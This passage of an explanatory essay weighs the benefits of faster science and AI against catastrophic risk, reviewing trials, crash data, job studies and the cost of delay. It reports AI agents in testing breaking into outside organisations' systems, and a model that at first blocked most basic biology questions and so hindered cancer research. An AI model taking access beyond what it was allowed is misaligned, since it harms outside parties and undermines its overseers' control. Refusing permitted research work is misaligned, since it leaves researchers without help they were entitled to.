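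A simplified case shows how the comparison works. Suppose a parent could delay the time of perils, and all scientific progress, by one year. During the perils everyone has an extra chance *d* of dying each year. If the parent's child dies, the grandchild is never born, so an extra year of danger costs 2*dU*, where *U* is the welfare in one lifetime. The year of science would raise the grandchild's lifetime welfare by a share *x* through higher income and a share *y* through longer life. The parent should let science continue if

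2*d* < *x* + *y*.

Clancy estimates *x* at 0.125 per cent and *y* at 0.261 per cent. Science is then worth the risk if *d* is below about 0.19 per cent.

His full model adds up welfare across the world's population over time. Each person's welfare in a year is 2 + ln(*income* ÷ *today's income*), or 0 if they are dead. Saving a year of healthy life today is therefore worth as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1 per cent for a year.

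The benefits arrive slowly. Clancy allows 20 years for a discovery to become a technology and another 54 for it to spread around the world. If science pauses for a year, then 74 years later income grows by 0.75 per cent for one year instead of 1 per cent, which leaves it permanently about 0.25 per cent lower than it would have been. He also credits science with 56 per cent of the rise in life expectancy. The danger comes much sooner, in about 2038, and reaches everyone almost at once, because viruses cross borders in weeks.

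Clancy also assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much, perhaps because of AI, that past trends stop being a useful guide. This assumption gives less weight to effects further in the future.

Clancy estimates the size of the danger using forecasts from the 2022 tournament, made by up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity specialists after the two groups had debated each other. The median superforecaster gave a 4 per cent chance that, by 2100, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years, and the median specialist gave about 10 per cent. From these and related forecasts, he derives an extra yearly risk of death of 0.0021 per cent for the superforecasters and 0.0385 per cent for the specialists. In today's population, that means about 170,000 and 3 million expected deaths a year, respectively.

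The table shows how much welfare a dollar spent on science produces, as a multiple of the welfare from giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| Extra yearly risk of death | Simple health model | Realistic health model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 331 | 69 |
| 0.0021% (superforecasters) | 326 | 68 |
| 0.0385% (specialists) | 239 | 48 |
| Risk at which the return is zero | 0.15% | 0.13% |

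In the simple model, a year of science permanently raises population growth, so its benefits build up over generations. In the realistic model, the number of births stays fixed, and health gains shrink as lifespans approach a limit of 120 years. Clancy prefers the realistic model, and his headline return of about 70 times the benchmark comes from it, but his headline break-even risk of about 0.15 per cent comes from the simple model.

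A risk of 0.15 per cent would mean about 12 million extra deaths a year, a fifth of all deaths today. The specialists' forecast is only a quarter of that, so faster science is worth the risk on either group's figures if engineered pandemics would kill many people but leave civilisation intact. If the perils began immediately instead of in 15 years, the specialists' return in the simple model would fall only from 239 to 227. If scientists have already made the dangerous discoveries, a pause can't delay the perils, and more science is beneficial at any level of risk.

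### How much future is at stake?

The result changes once Clancy includes extinction, because extinction also destroys all the welfare later generations would have had. He derives a yearly extinction risk during the perils of 1 in 625,000 from the superforecasters' answers and 1 in 4,375 from the specialists' answers, about 140 times as high.

Bringing the perils forward by a year adds a 1 in 4,375 chance of losing the whole future. On the specialists' figures, Clancy's realistic model implies that the other effects of a year of science add up to a net gain of about 0.0215 years of the present population's welfare, or eight days. The gain and the expected loss are equal if the future is worth about 95 years of present welfare (0.0215 × 4,375 is 94, and a small correction gives 95). If the future is worth more than that, faster science does more harm than good. In the simple model, the threshold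 is 472 years.

With the superforecasters' figures, the threshold is about 19,000 years in the realistic model and 91,000 in the simple one. The discount rate therefore matters a great deal. If incomes grow by 1 per cent a year and the population stays the same, the future is worth 95 years of present welfare at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, and 19,000 years at 0.05 per cent. Someone who believes the specialists and expects civilisation to last a few more centuries should probably oppose faster science, unless they heavily discount later generations' welfare.

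Clancy gives three reasons to trust the superforecasters more. First, the forecasters who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower extinction risks, which may mean they understood the arguments better. Second, people who worried most about AI also gave higher probabilities to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts (0.14 per cent by 2100, compared with 0.01 per cent among those who worried least). This suggests that some pessimism comes from temperament, and pessimists may be more likely to become specialists in catastrophe. Third, specialists' forecasts in an earlier study implied about 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, but apparently only one took place.

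The track record is weak evidence. If the true expected number of attacks was 2.75, there was about a 24 per cent chance of seeing one or none. Superforecasters also earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction.

Clancy thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the superforecasters are right. He also allows a 50 per cent chance that it is too late for a pause to delay the perils, and a 50 per cent chance that faster science would shorten the perils by bringing defences sooner. Together these leave about a 6 per cent chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He concludes that governments and donors should treat speeding up science and reducing its dangers as separate goals.

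But even a 6 per cent chance that the specialists are right about the risk implies roughly a 1 in 70,000 chance of extinction for each year that science brings the perils forward. That risk outweighs the benefits if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare, though this is less clear if faster science might also prevent extinction by shortening the perils.

The good record of past technologies supports Clancy's estimates of the benefits. It can't settle the disagreement about extinction, because both groups of forecasters already knew that record.

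### What should AI be compared with?

Clancy leaves the direct risks of AI out of his model, partly because companies, rather than the academic scientists he studies, drive AI progress. People who estimate those risks often start by comparing AI to something more familiar, and their choice of comparison largely determines their conclusions.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, because organisations take decades to change how they work. People would then have time to notice and correct harms, and the long record of useful inventions would be relevant. But the comparison depends on people remaining in control of AI. Earlier technologies did not pursue goals of their own, so the record can't show what happens when a technology does.

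Others compare AI with weapons. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. AI could help small groups design pathogens, and rival states have a reason to rush its development. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1 per cent chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. The record for nuclear weapons is short and includes many near misses. But AI has many peaceful uses, so restricting it would mean giving up more than restricting bombs does, and software is far easier to copy than uranium is to enrich.

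The most pessimistic comparison is with the arrival of a more capable species. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that gorillas' survival now depends on human decisions, though humans bear them no ill will. Bostrom thinks the superior technology of *Homo sapiens* probably helped to drive the Neanderthals and Denisovans to extinction, and that European ships and weapons could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. The less capable side has mostly fared terribly in these cases. But unlike the Neanderthals, who did not design their rivals, people choose how to train AI systems, and can test them and decide whether to use them. The main dispute is over how well this would work with systems more capable than their makers.

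Someone estimating the risk from AI can combine several comparisons. Suppose they give earlier inventions a weight of 80 per cent, weapons 15 per cent and a new species 5 per cent, and put the corresponding risks of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, 3 per cent and 50 per cent. The weighted risk is about 3 per cent, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the species comparison. Moving four points of weight from the species to earlier inventions would lower the risk to about 1 per cent. Keeping the original weights but treating earlier inventions as perfectly safe would leave it at about 3 per cent.

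## What benefits and harms of AI have been measured so far?

By late 2026, people could judge AI by its own short record as well as by comparing it with electricity, weapons or a new species. Researchers have measured its effects on cancer screening, road crashes and jobs, and have asked users what it is worth to them.

The quality of this evidence varies a lot. Randomised trials are the most reliable, because people get the technology at random and the groups differ in little else. A natural experiment can be nearly as reliable, as when American cities built water filters in different years. Most studies of AI are less reliable than either, because they compare groups that also differ in other ways, rely on models, or accept a company's unverified account of what happened.

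### Cancer screening and new medicines

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women. For half the women, two radiologists read each breast X-ray, as is usual. For the other half, AI software assigned each X-ray to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. The Swedish Cancer Society, the country's regional cancer centres and the government paid for the trial. According to *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, no other randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening had yet reported results.

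The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The medical news site ecancer reported this as a 12 per cent reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers set out to show that AI was no more than 20 per cent worse than two radiologists, and they did.

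Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and that about 82 and 93 more, respectively, were diagnosed between screenings over the next two years. So AI helped find about 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. We can't tell from the trial how many were of each kind, and it was too small and too short to show whether AI prevented deaths.

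One randomised trial, reported in 2024, did find an effect on deaths. Researchers in Taiwan gave doctors an AI warning when a patient's heart trace suggested a high risk of dying. Among about 16,000 hospital patients, 3.6 per cent of those in the AI group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. That is seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, though the difference was barely large enough to rule out chance.

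Medicines take longer to show results. Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis designed with the help of AI, is one of the first such drugs to succeed in late-stage trials. Two randomised trials compared it with a placebo and with an older pill (Dermatology Times, 2026), and more than half the patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks (Reuters, *Takeda’s AI-crafted psoriasis pill succeeds in late-stage studies*, 2025). In a third trial, of 606 people, it cleared the skin completely in over 35 per cent of patients, more than 2.5 times the rate for a rival drug (ChemXplore, *Takeda's zasocitinib outperforms deucravacitinib in Phase 3 psoriasis head-to-head*). Serious side effects were uncommon but more frequent than with the placebo (3 per cent compared with under 1 per cent), and in July 2026 the maker, Takeda, still planned to apply for American approval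 (AJMC, 2026).

Takeda's trials are good evidence that the pill works, but they don't measure the benefit of using AI, because no trial compared drugs found with AI to drugs found without it. Chemists might have found a similar pill without AI a few years later, and several treatments for psoriasis already exist.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It says its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury over 270 million miles to June 2026 than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death.

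Waymo's detailed figures run to March 2026 and cover 220.6 million miles. Its cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent below the human rate of 3.91. Waymo calculates the human rate from police records for the same areas, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It then raises that rate because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.7 and the reduction about 73 per cent. Waymo does not correct the human rate for serious crashes. Its cars had about 3 of these, and human drivers would have had about 50 over the same distance.

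An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, found that driverless Waymo cars had a crash rate 68 per cent lower than human drivers in the same four cities, The Drive reports. It compared about 50 million Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles. The study covered 2021 to 2024 and counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, which TechSpot attributes to the small number of miles driven there while Waymo was still testing. TechSpot adds that companies must report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can calculate crash rates only for companies that choose to disclose their mileage.

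Both comparisons are with the average for human drivers, which includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. A passenger who would otherwise have taken a bus, or a taxi with a sober driver, gains less safety. Waymo says no public data is good enough to compare its cars with taxi drivers. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. Still, these taxis are very probably safer than the average driver on those roads, because the reduction in injuries is large and the independent result is similar.

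The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Americans have roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven, so human drivers would have caused only three or four in 270 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had prevented all of them, chance could account for much of the difference.

### What users say AI is worth

Chatbots affect far more people than driverless taxis do, but most of their users pay nothing, so sales are a poor measure of what users gain. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month for a sum between $1 and $500. The 1,908 users asked in March 2026 needed $124.50 on average. With 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion of consumer surplus a year.

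The same team's first estimate was $97 billion for 2024, which Collis calculated from 82.3 million users at $98 a month. An article by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), compares this with the main companies' American revenue of about $7 billion. The latest estimate, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion in July 2026, or about 0.6 per cent of American GDP. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so all of the latest rise came from new users.

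These figures are weaker evidence than the earlier experiments with Facebook, because the offer was hypothetical and users who refused it gave up no real money. The average also depends heavily on a minority of users. The median user in March would have accepted $11.48, while 12 per cent refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, those who refused contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average. If every user valued the tools at the median, the total would be $16 billion instead of $172 billion.

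Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the total may be too low, because they count nobody's valuation above $500. But they leave out harms to other people, and they didn't ask how much users would need to be paid to give up access if everyone else lost it too. That amount could be very different, as Bursztyn and colleagues found with TikTok.

### Jobs for young workers

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses American payroll records from ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. The paper ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young workers' employment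 in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6 per cent. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

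Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive, and their own checks are a reason for caution about attributing them to AI. When they compared individual occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work left 8 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Differences in education could explain the gap instead of AI. But AI could also be reducing employment most in occupations with many graduates, if chatbots are best at the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring. Adjusting for education would then remove part of AI's effect.

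Remote work is the main rival explanation. Managers may find beginners harder to supervise and train remotely, and the jobs people can do at home are largely the ones AI can help with. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025, with support from a British public research council. High exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of hires going to junior workers when analysed separately. The effect of remote work remained when both were analysed together, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

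The timing of the fall in junior hiring is also evidence against AI as the cause. The economist David Deming, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, points out that the fall began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. The New York Fed found that remote work explained the rise in unemployment among young graduates better than AI did, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Temple University (2026) reports similar results from the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower pay for new workers in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, even though they are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

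Remote work doesn't explain the whole gap, however. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for it using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the gap between occupations shrank only from 18 points to 15. The overall gap they measured also grew from 15 to 19 per cent between July 2025 and June 2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data end and long after the move to remote work. There is good evidence that young workers in exposed jobs have fallen behind, but AI could account for anything from very little to most of the decline.

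### Deaths, fraud and break-ins

Several families have sued chatbot companies over suicides. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents say ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

Such cases may show that a chatbot harmed one person, but they can't show its effect on suicide overall. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and that about 0.15 per cent of them, or 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, some 70,000 of the 800 million users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot made no difference. If it raised or lowered their risk by 1 per cent, about 700 more or fewer of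 them would die each year, a difference that would not be visible in national statistics. Court records would not show the overall effect either, because deaths that a chatbot helped to prevent don't lead to lawsuits.

Estimates of deaths from data-centre pollution come from models. *The Unpaid Toll*, a 2024 study by researchers at Caltech and the University of California, Riverside, used the EPA's model of how emissions affect health. It projected that American data centres could cause about 1,300 early deaths in 2030 through pollution from their diesel generators and the power stations that supply them. Many data centres do work unrelated to AI, and the projection shares the uncertainty of other air-pollution estimates.

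It is easier to find examples of AI-enabled fraud than to measure the total losses. In 2024 criminals used faked video of an employee's colleagues at the engineering firm Arup to trick him into sending them about $25 million of the firm's money. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion of losses from internet crime that year, but most kinds of online fraud existed before chatbots, so the total is a poor measure of how much AI added.

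AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, have also broken into other organisations' computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. The evidence comes from company statements and outside investigation, and it describes damage to computer systems rather than to people.

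### Set against 60 million deaths a year

The table lists what is known about deaths, with the strongest kinds of evidence first.

| Source of the effect | Evidence | Deaths prevented or caused |
|---|---|---|
| AI warnings from heart traces | Randomised trial | 7 fewer per 1,000 patients in one trial |
| AI in breast screening | Randomised trial | Not measured |
| Psoriasis pill | Randomised trials of the pill, not of AI | None yet, as it awaits approval |
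| Driverless taxis | Comparison of crash rates | At most three or four prevented in total |
| Fewer jobs for young workers | Comparison of payrolls | Not measured |
| Data-centre pollution | Model | About 1,300 a year in the United States by 2030 |
| Chatbots and suicide | Individual cases | Some alleged, net effect unknown |
| Break-ins by AI agents | Company statements and outside investigation | None disclosed |

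None of these effects is visible in the world's death rate. The 1,300 deaths from pollution would be about one in 46,000 of all deaths. Breast cancer kills about 670,000 women a year, so even if AI screening prevented one in twenty of those deaths, total deaths worldwide would fall by only about 0.05 per cent. The two main estimates of world deaths for 2023 differ by over 1.6 million, so AI could be preventing or causing several hundred thousand deaths a year without anyone noticing it in the totals. An effect that large would probably show up in the figures for a particular disease or country, but a few thousand deaths might not.

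AI's measured benefits so far are mostly convenience and saved work. At a value of $10 million per statistical life, the $183 billion a year in benefits to American users would offset about 18,000 deaths a year. The $16 billion total based on the median user would offset only 1,600, not far above the number of deaths forecast from data-centre pollution alone.

### Why the larger dispute remains open

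The people who disagree most about AI largely agree on these figures. Suppose one person thinks AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000. If both expect the danger to come from systems far more capable than today's, both would have predicted no catastrophe by 2026, so the lack of one gives neither much reason to change their mind. The same is true of the benefits. Someone who expects AI to cure ageing and someone who expects only a few better drugs could both have predicted a successful psoriasis drug by now.

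The measurements also lag behind the technology. The women in the Swedish trial had their X-rays in 2021 and 2022, and the insurers' study of Waymo ends in 2024. A trial of a cancer drug designed by a 2026 system might not have results until the mid-2030s, by which time developers will have replaced that system many times. These studies can show whether a particular tool is worth using, but they will always measure weaker systems than the ones people are arguing about.

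Judging the break-ins by their death toll understates their relevance to the argument about catastrophe. Like the burst tyres on Concorde, they are an early step in a sequence that could end in disaster, and they happened while the developers were supposed to be in control. People have often learned from early, survivable failures like these. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, as we would expect from Mokyr's account of damage and repair, but the pause doesn't show that the repair will work on more capable systems.

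## What does delay cost, and what would delaying AI cost?

Delaying a dangerous technology also delays its benefits, and some people die whom it would have saved. Researchers have estimated this loss for medicines, nuclear power and driverless cars. In each case, the loss depends heavily on what people used in the meantime.

### Medicines that arrived late

Regulators can err by approving a harmful product or by keeping out a useful one. The Hudson Institute's *Technological Innovation*, an essay from the 1970s, gives two examples of useful products that cautious officials might have kept out. Aspirin can cause stomach bleeding and ulcers, so it might not win approval if it were a new drug. And if American officials in 1890 had correctly predicted that cars would kill 50,000 people a year, they would probably have banned them.

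Thalidomide is the best-known case of the opposite mistake. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies before manufacturers withdrew it in the early 1960s. Most American women escaped because Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence that it was safe.

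The scandal led Congress to change the law in 1962. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe, and now they also had to show that it worked. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16. He estimated the consumer surplus that patients lost, subtracted the money they no longer wasted on useless drugs, and found a net loss equal to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all drug purchases. Some of the fall had other causes, since British companies were also getting fewer new medicines for their research spending. But thalidomide is a poor defence of the 1962 requirement, because the older safety rule had already kept the drug off the American market.

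The most-quoted estimate of lives lost to delay concerns beta blockers, which slow the heart. The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, which British doctors had used since 1970, could save 10,000 Americans a year by preventing second heart attacks. The FDA approved no beta blocker for that purpose until 1981, so its critics hold it responsible for tens of thousands of deaths. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and scarred the lining of the abdomen in others, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Most doctors were persuaded to use safer beta blockers after a heart attack by trials that reported only in 1981. In the American trial, 7.2 per cent of patients taking propranolol died over about two years, compared with 9.8 per cent of those taking a placebo. Americans could perhaps have had this benefit sooner, but critics who blame the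 FDA for 10,000 deaths a year are judging it by knowledge it didn't yet have.

How strict a drug trial should be depends on whether rejecting a good drug does more harm than approving a useless one. Regulators usually set the standard so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing by luck. Suppose companies test 100 drugs that work and 100 that don't, in trials large enough to detect 80 per cent of the working ones at that standard. Regulators then reject 20 good drugs and approve two or three useless ones. If they allow a 25 per cent chance of passing by luck in the same trials, they reject about two good drugs and approve 25 useless ones. In this example, the looser standard is better if rejecting a good drug does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as approving a useless one.

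Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat did this calculation in more detail in 2019, using data on how much harm each disease does. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best threshold was between 24 and 28 per cent. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, stricter than the usual rule. People with little to lose should accept more risk, but that argument applies to a whole population only if most of its members have little to lose.

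### Reactors and driverless cars

After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months and closed the last three in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha compared what happened with a model in which the reactors kept running. Coal-fired stations and imported electricity had filled most of the gap. In a 2019 version of their study, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The cost of the phase-out far exceeded even high estimates of the benefit from fewer accidents and less nuclear waste.

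Coal caused almost all these deaths. If wind farms had replaced the reactors, few people would have died from the switch, though Germany could have used the same wind farms to close coal stations instead. Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, blames much of the hostility to nuclear power on images of bombs and poisoned landscapes that influenced people more than its record did.

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Across hundreds of scenarios, allowing the cars earlier nearly always saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

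The early gain is small. If driverless cars were 10 per cent safer than human drivers and did a tenth of American driving, they would prevent about 400 of the country's 40,000 road deaths a year. Most of the advantage comes later, because the cars improve with experience and are already widespread by the time they are very safe. The model could overestimate this advantage if an early crash turned the public against all driverless cars.

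In all these cases, people could correct the mistake of moving too early by withdrawing a drug or recalling a car, but nobody could undo an existential catastrophe. Anyone deciding whether to delay AI therefore has to compare the lives lost by waiting with the chance that everyone dies.

### The sum for one year

About 62 million people die each year. Suppose that mature AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths. A one-year delay in reaching that point would then mean about 6.2 million more deaths, or 0.08 per cent of the 8.2 billion people alive. Among people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.08 percentage points.

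In general, if AI would prevent a share *s* of the *R* deaths each year, and *N* people are alive, the reduction in extinction risk that offsets a year's delay is

*s* × *R* ÷ *N*.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost per year of delay | Reduction in extinction risk that offsets them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 million | 0.008 points (1 in 13,000) |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 0.08 points (1 in 1,300) |
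| 15% | 9.3 million | 0.11 points (1 in 880) |
| 50% | 31 million | 0.38 points (1 in 260) |
| 100% | 62 million | 0.76 points (1 in 130) |

Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* reports almost 10 million cancer deaths a year, so preventing nearly all of them would correspond roughly to the 15 per cent row.

The total is the same if AI's benefits arrive gradually. Suppose the share of deaths AI prevents rises steadily from zero to 10 per cent over 20 years. A year's delay then lowers that share by half a percentage point in each of those years, which adds up to 10 per cent of one year's deaths.

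Whether a year's delay reduces the risk enough to justify it depends on the size of the original risk. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent and a year of safety research removes a twentieth of it, the risk falls by 0.5 percentage points, more than six times the reduction needed in the 10 per cent row. If the chance is only 1 in 1,000, a year of research would have to remove about three-quarters of it to achieve the same needed reduction.

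Counting deaths is misleading, however, because medicine only postpones them. People alive today have roughly 40 years left on average, so extinction would mean losing about 330 billion years of life. If AI mainly helped old people and gave each person it saved another ten years, a year's delay would mean losing 62 million years of life. Reducing extinction risk by 0.02 percentage points would offset that loss. If AI mainly saved small children, as vaccines did, and each gained 66 years, the average for vaccines, the reduction would have to be 0.12 percentage points.

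A treatment that stopped ageing would add far more years to each life it saved, but extinction would then deprive everyone else of those extra years too. If each person stood to gain 500 years, the 500 would appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out, giving the same figures as in the table.

The sum also leaves out everyone not yet born. The Hudson Institute's essay compares killing everyone in the next generation with killing a tenth of a per cent of each of the next 1,000 generations. The number of deaths is about the same, but only the first ends human history. On an impersonal view, which counts the future lives that would be lost, a much smaller reduction in extinction risk would justify a year's delay. *Why I reject the longtermist argument* replies that if AI systems replaced humanity, intelligent life could still spread across the universe, so the loss would fall mostly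 on the eight billion people alive now. This argument holds only if the AI systems' future would be worth about as much as ours.

### Would cures come later?

The calculation assumes that delaying frontier AI (the most capable systems) by a year would delay cures by a year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the most optimistic view of what those systems could do for medicine in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners could compress up to a century of biological progress into five to ten years, and might cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent.

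In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, Emma Pierson, an AI researcher whom Amodei once mentored, doubts that AI will cure cancer soon. She has more reason than most to hope Amodei is right, because she carries a mutation that gives her a one in four risk of breast cancer by age 40, and surgeons recently removed her ovaries. A chess program can play itself millions of times and see exactly who won, but cancer researchers have limited data, cannot experiment freely on patients, and have to wait for biological experiments and clinical trials to finish.

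Waiting for trial results limits how much AI can speed up drug development. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover, seven to test in people and one to approve. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4. Amodei anticipated this objection and argued that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. The statistics support him up to a point, since a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. But doctors still have to wait for the outcome. The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, for example, followed women for two years to count the cancers that radiologists had missed.

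Delaying a discovery by a year can delay treatment by a full year, even when trials are slow. If testing takes eight years, a cure that researchers find in 2030 reaches patients in 2038, and one they find in 2031 reaches them in 2039. Delay does less harm when promising drugs are already waiting for trials. If hospitals can run 50 cancer trials a year and have 200 drugs waiting, they will run 50 even if a slowdown cuts the list to 180.

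AI might still have improved the choice of which 50 to test. *Must AI cure cancer?* (Faster, Please!) cites a Goldman Sachs analysis of about 100 drug candidates developed with AI. The analysis found an overall success rate of about 10 per cent, compared with 6 per cent historically, with the biggest gains in early trials. Few of these drugs have completed the last stage, so the 10 per cent is still more a projection than a count of approved medicines. Firms that use AI may also choose easier targets.

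Some obstacles to new drugs have little to do with discovery. In *F Cancer*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus draws on work by the physician Emilia Javorsky, who points out that new antibiotics earn little because doctors have to use them sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant. The drug tanespimycin was hard to produce and its patent was close to expiring, so further investment was difficult to justify, and better AI would not have changed the patent date. Marcus still thinks better algorithms matter, because drugs that work in animals often prove unsafe in people and nobody understands biology well enough to predict which ones will.

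Faster research can also be narrower. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a study of 41 million scientific papers in which researchers who used AI published three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5 per cent. Ambitious scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, so the threefold difference probably overstates AI's effect. Slow Boring's *Can AI Cure Cancer?* reports that journalist Kelsey Piper expects cancer treatment to keep improving at roughly the rate of the past 40 years, because AI language models do best at tasks whose answers people can check.

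If she is right, a delay does little harm because frontier AI adds little. But all this evidence concerns systems weaker than the ones Amodei described, which might run better experiments as well as read more papers. A year's delay could plausibly lead to anywhere from well under a million additional deaths to several million. The higher figures require AI that removes obstacles in trials and delivery as well as in the laboratory.

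### Could medical AI continue during a slowdown?

A slowdown need not stop doctors and scientists from using existing AI. Rodriguez (2026) stresses in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that people could keep using today's models even if companies built nothing more powerful, and thinks those models alone could transform medicine. Pierson makes a similar point about AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins very accurately but has not yet revolutionised drug development. According to a column in Townhall, the FDA had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI by June 2026. Most of their benefits don't depend on a more capable chatbot, and few of the devices have shown measurable effects on death rates yet.

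Governments could also steer research away from AI that builds better AI. In *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, Thayer (2026) wants the industry to shift from self-improvement to curing cancer. This would avoid much of the conflict if the two kinds of work were easy to separate.

Medical AI and general-purpose AI overlap, however. Townhall's columnist notes that scientists already use general-purpose models to look for antibiotics and that Anthropic has set up its own biology laboratories. A limit on training general models would slow some of this work, even if it exempted narrow medical tools. A model that understands viruses well enough to design treatments might also help someone make a weapon. Pierson writes that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the company at first blocked most basic biology questions to prevent such misuse, which made the model less useful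 for cancer research than its weaker predecessors.

A sensible slowdown would therefore probably do some harm, but less than the calculated figure. If existing models and specialised tools could deliver three-quarters of the benefit on time, delaying the rest by a year would lead to about 1.6 million deaths instead of 6.2 million, and a reduction of 0.02 percentage points in extinction risk would offset them.

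### The argument over pacing

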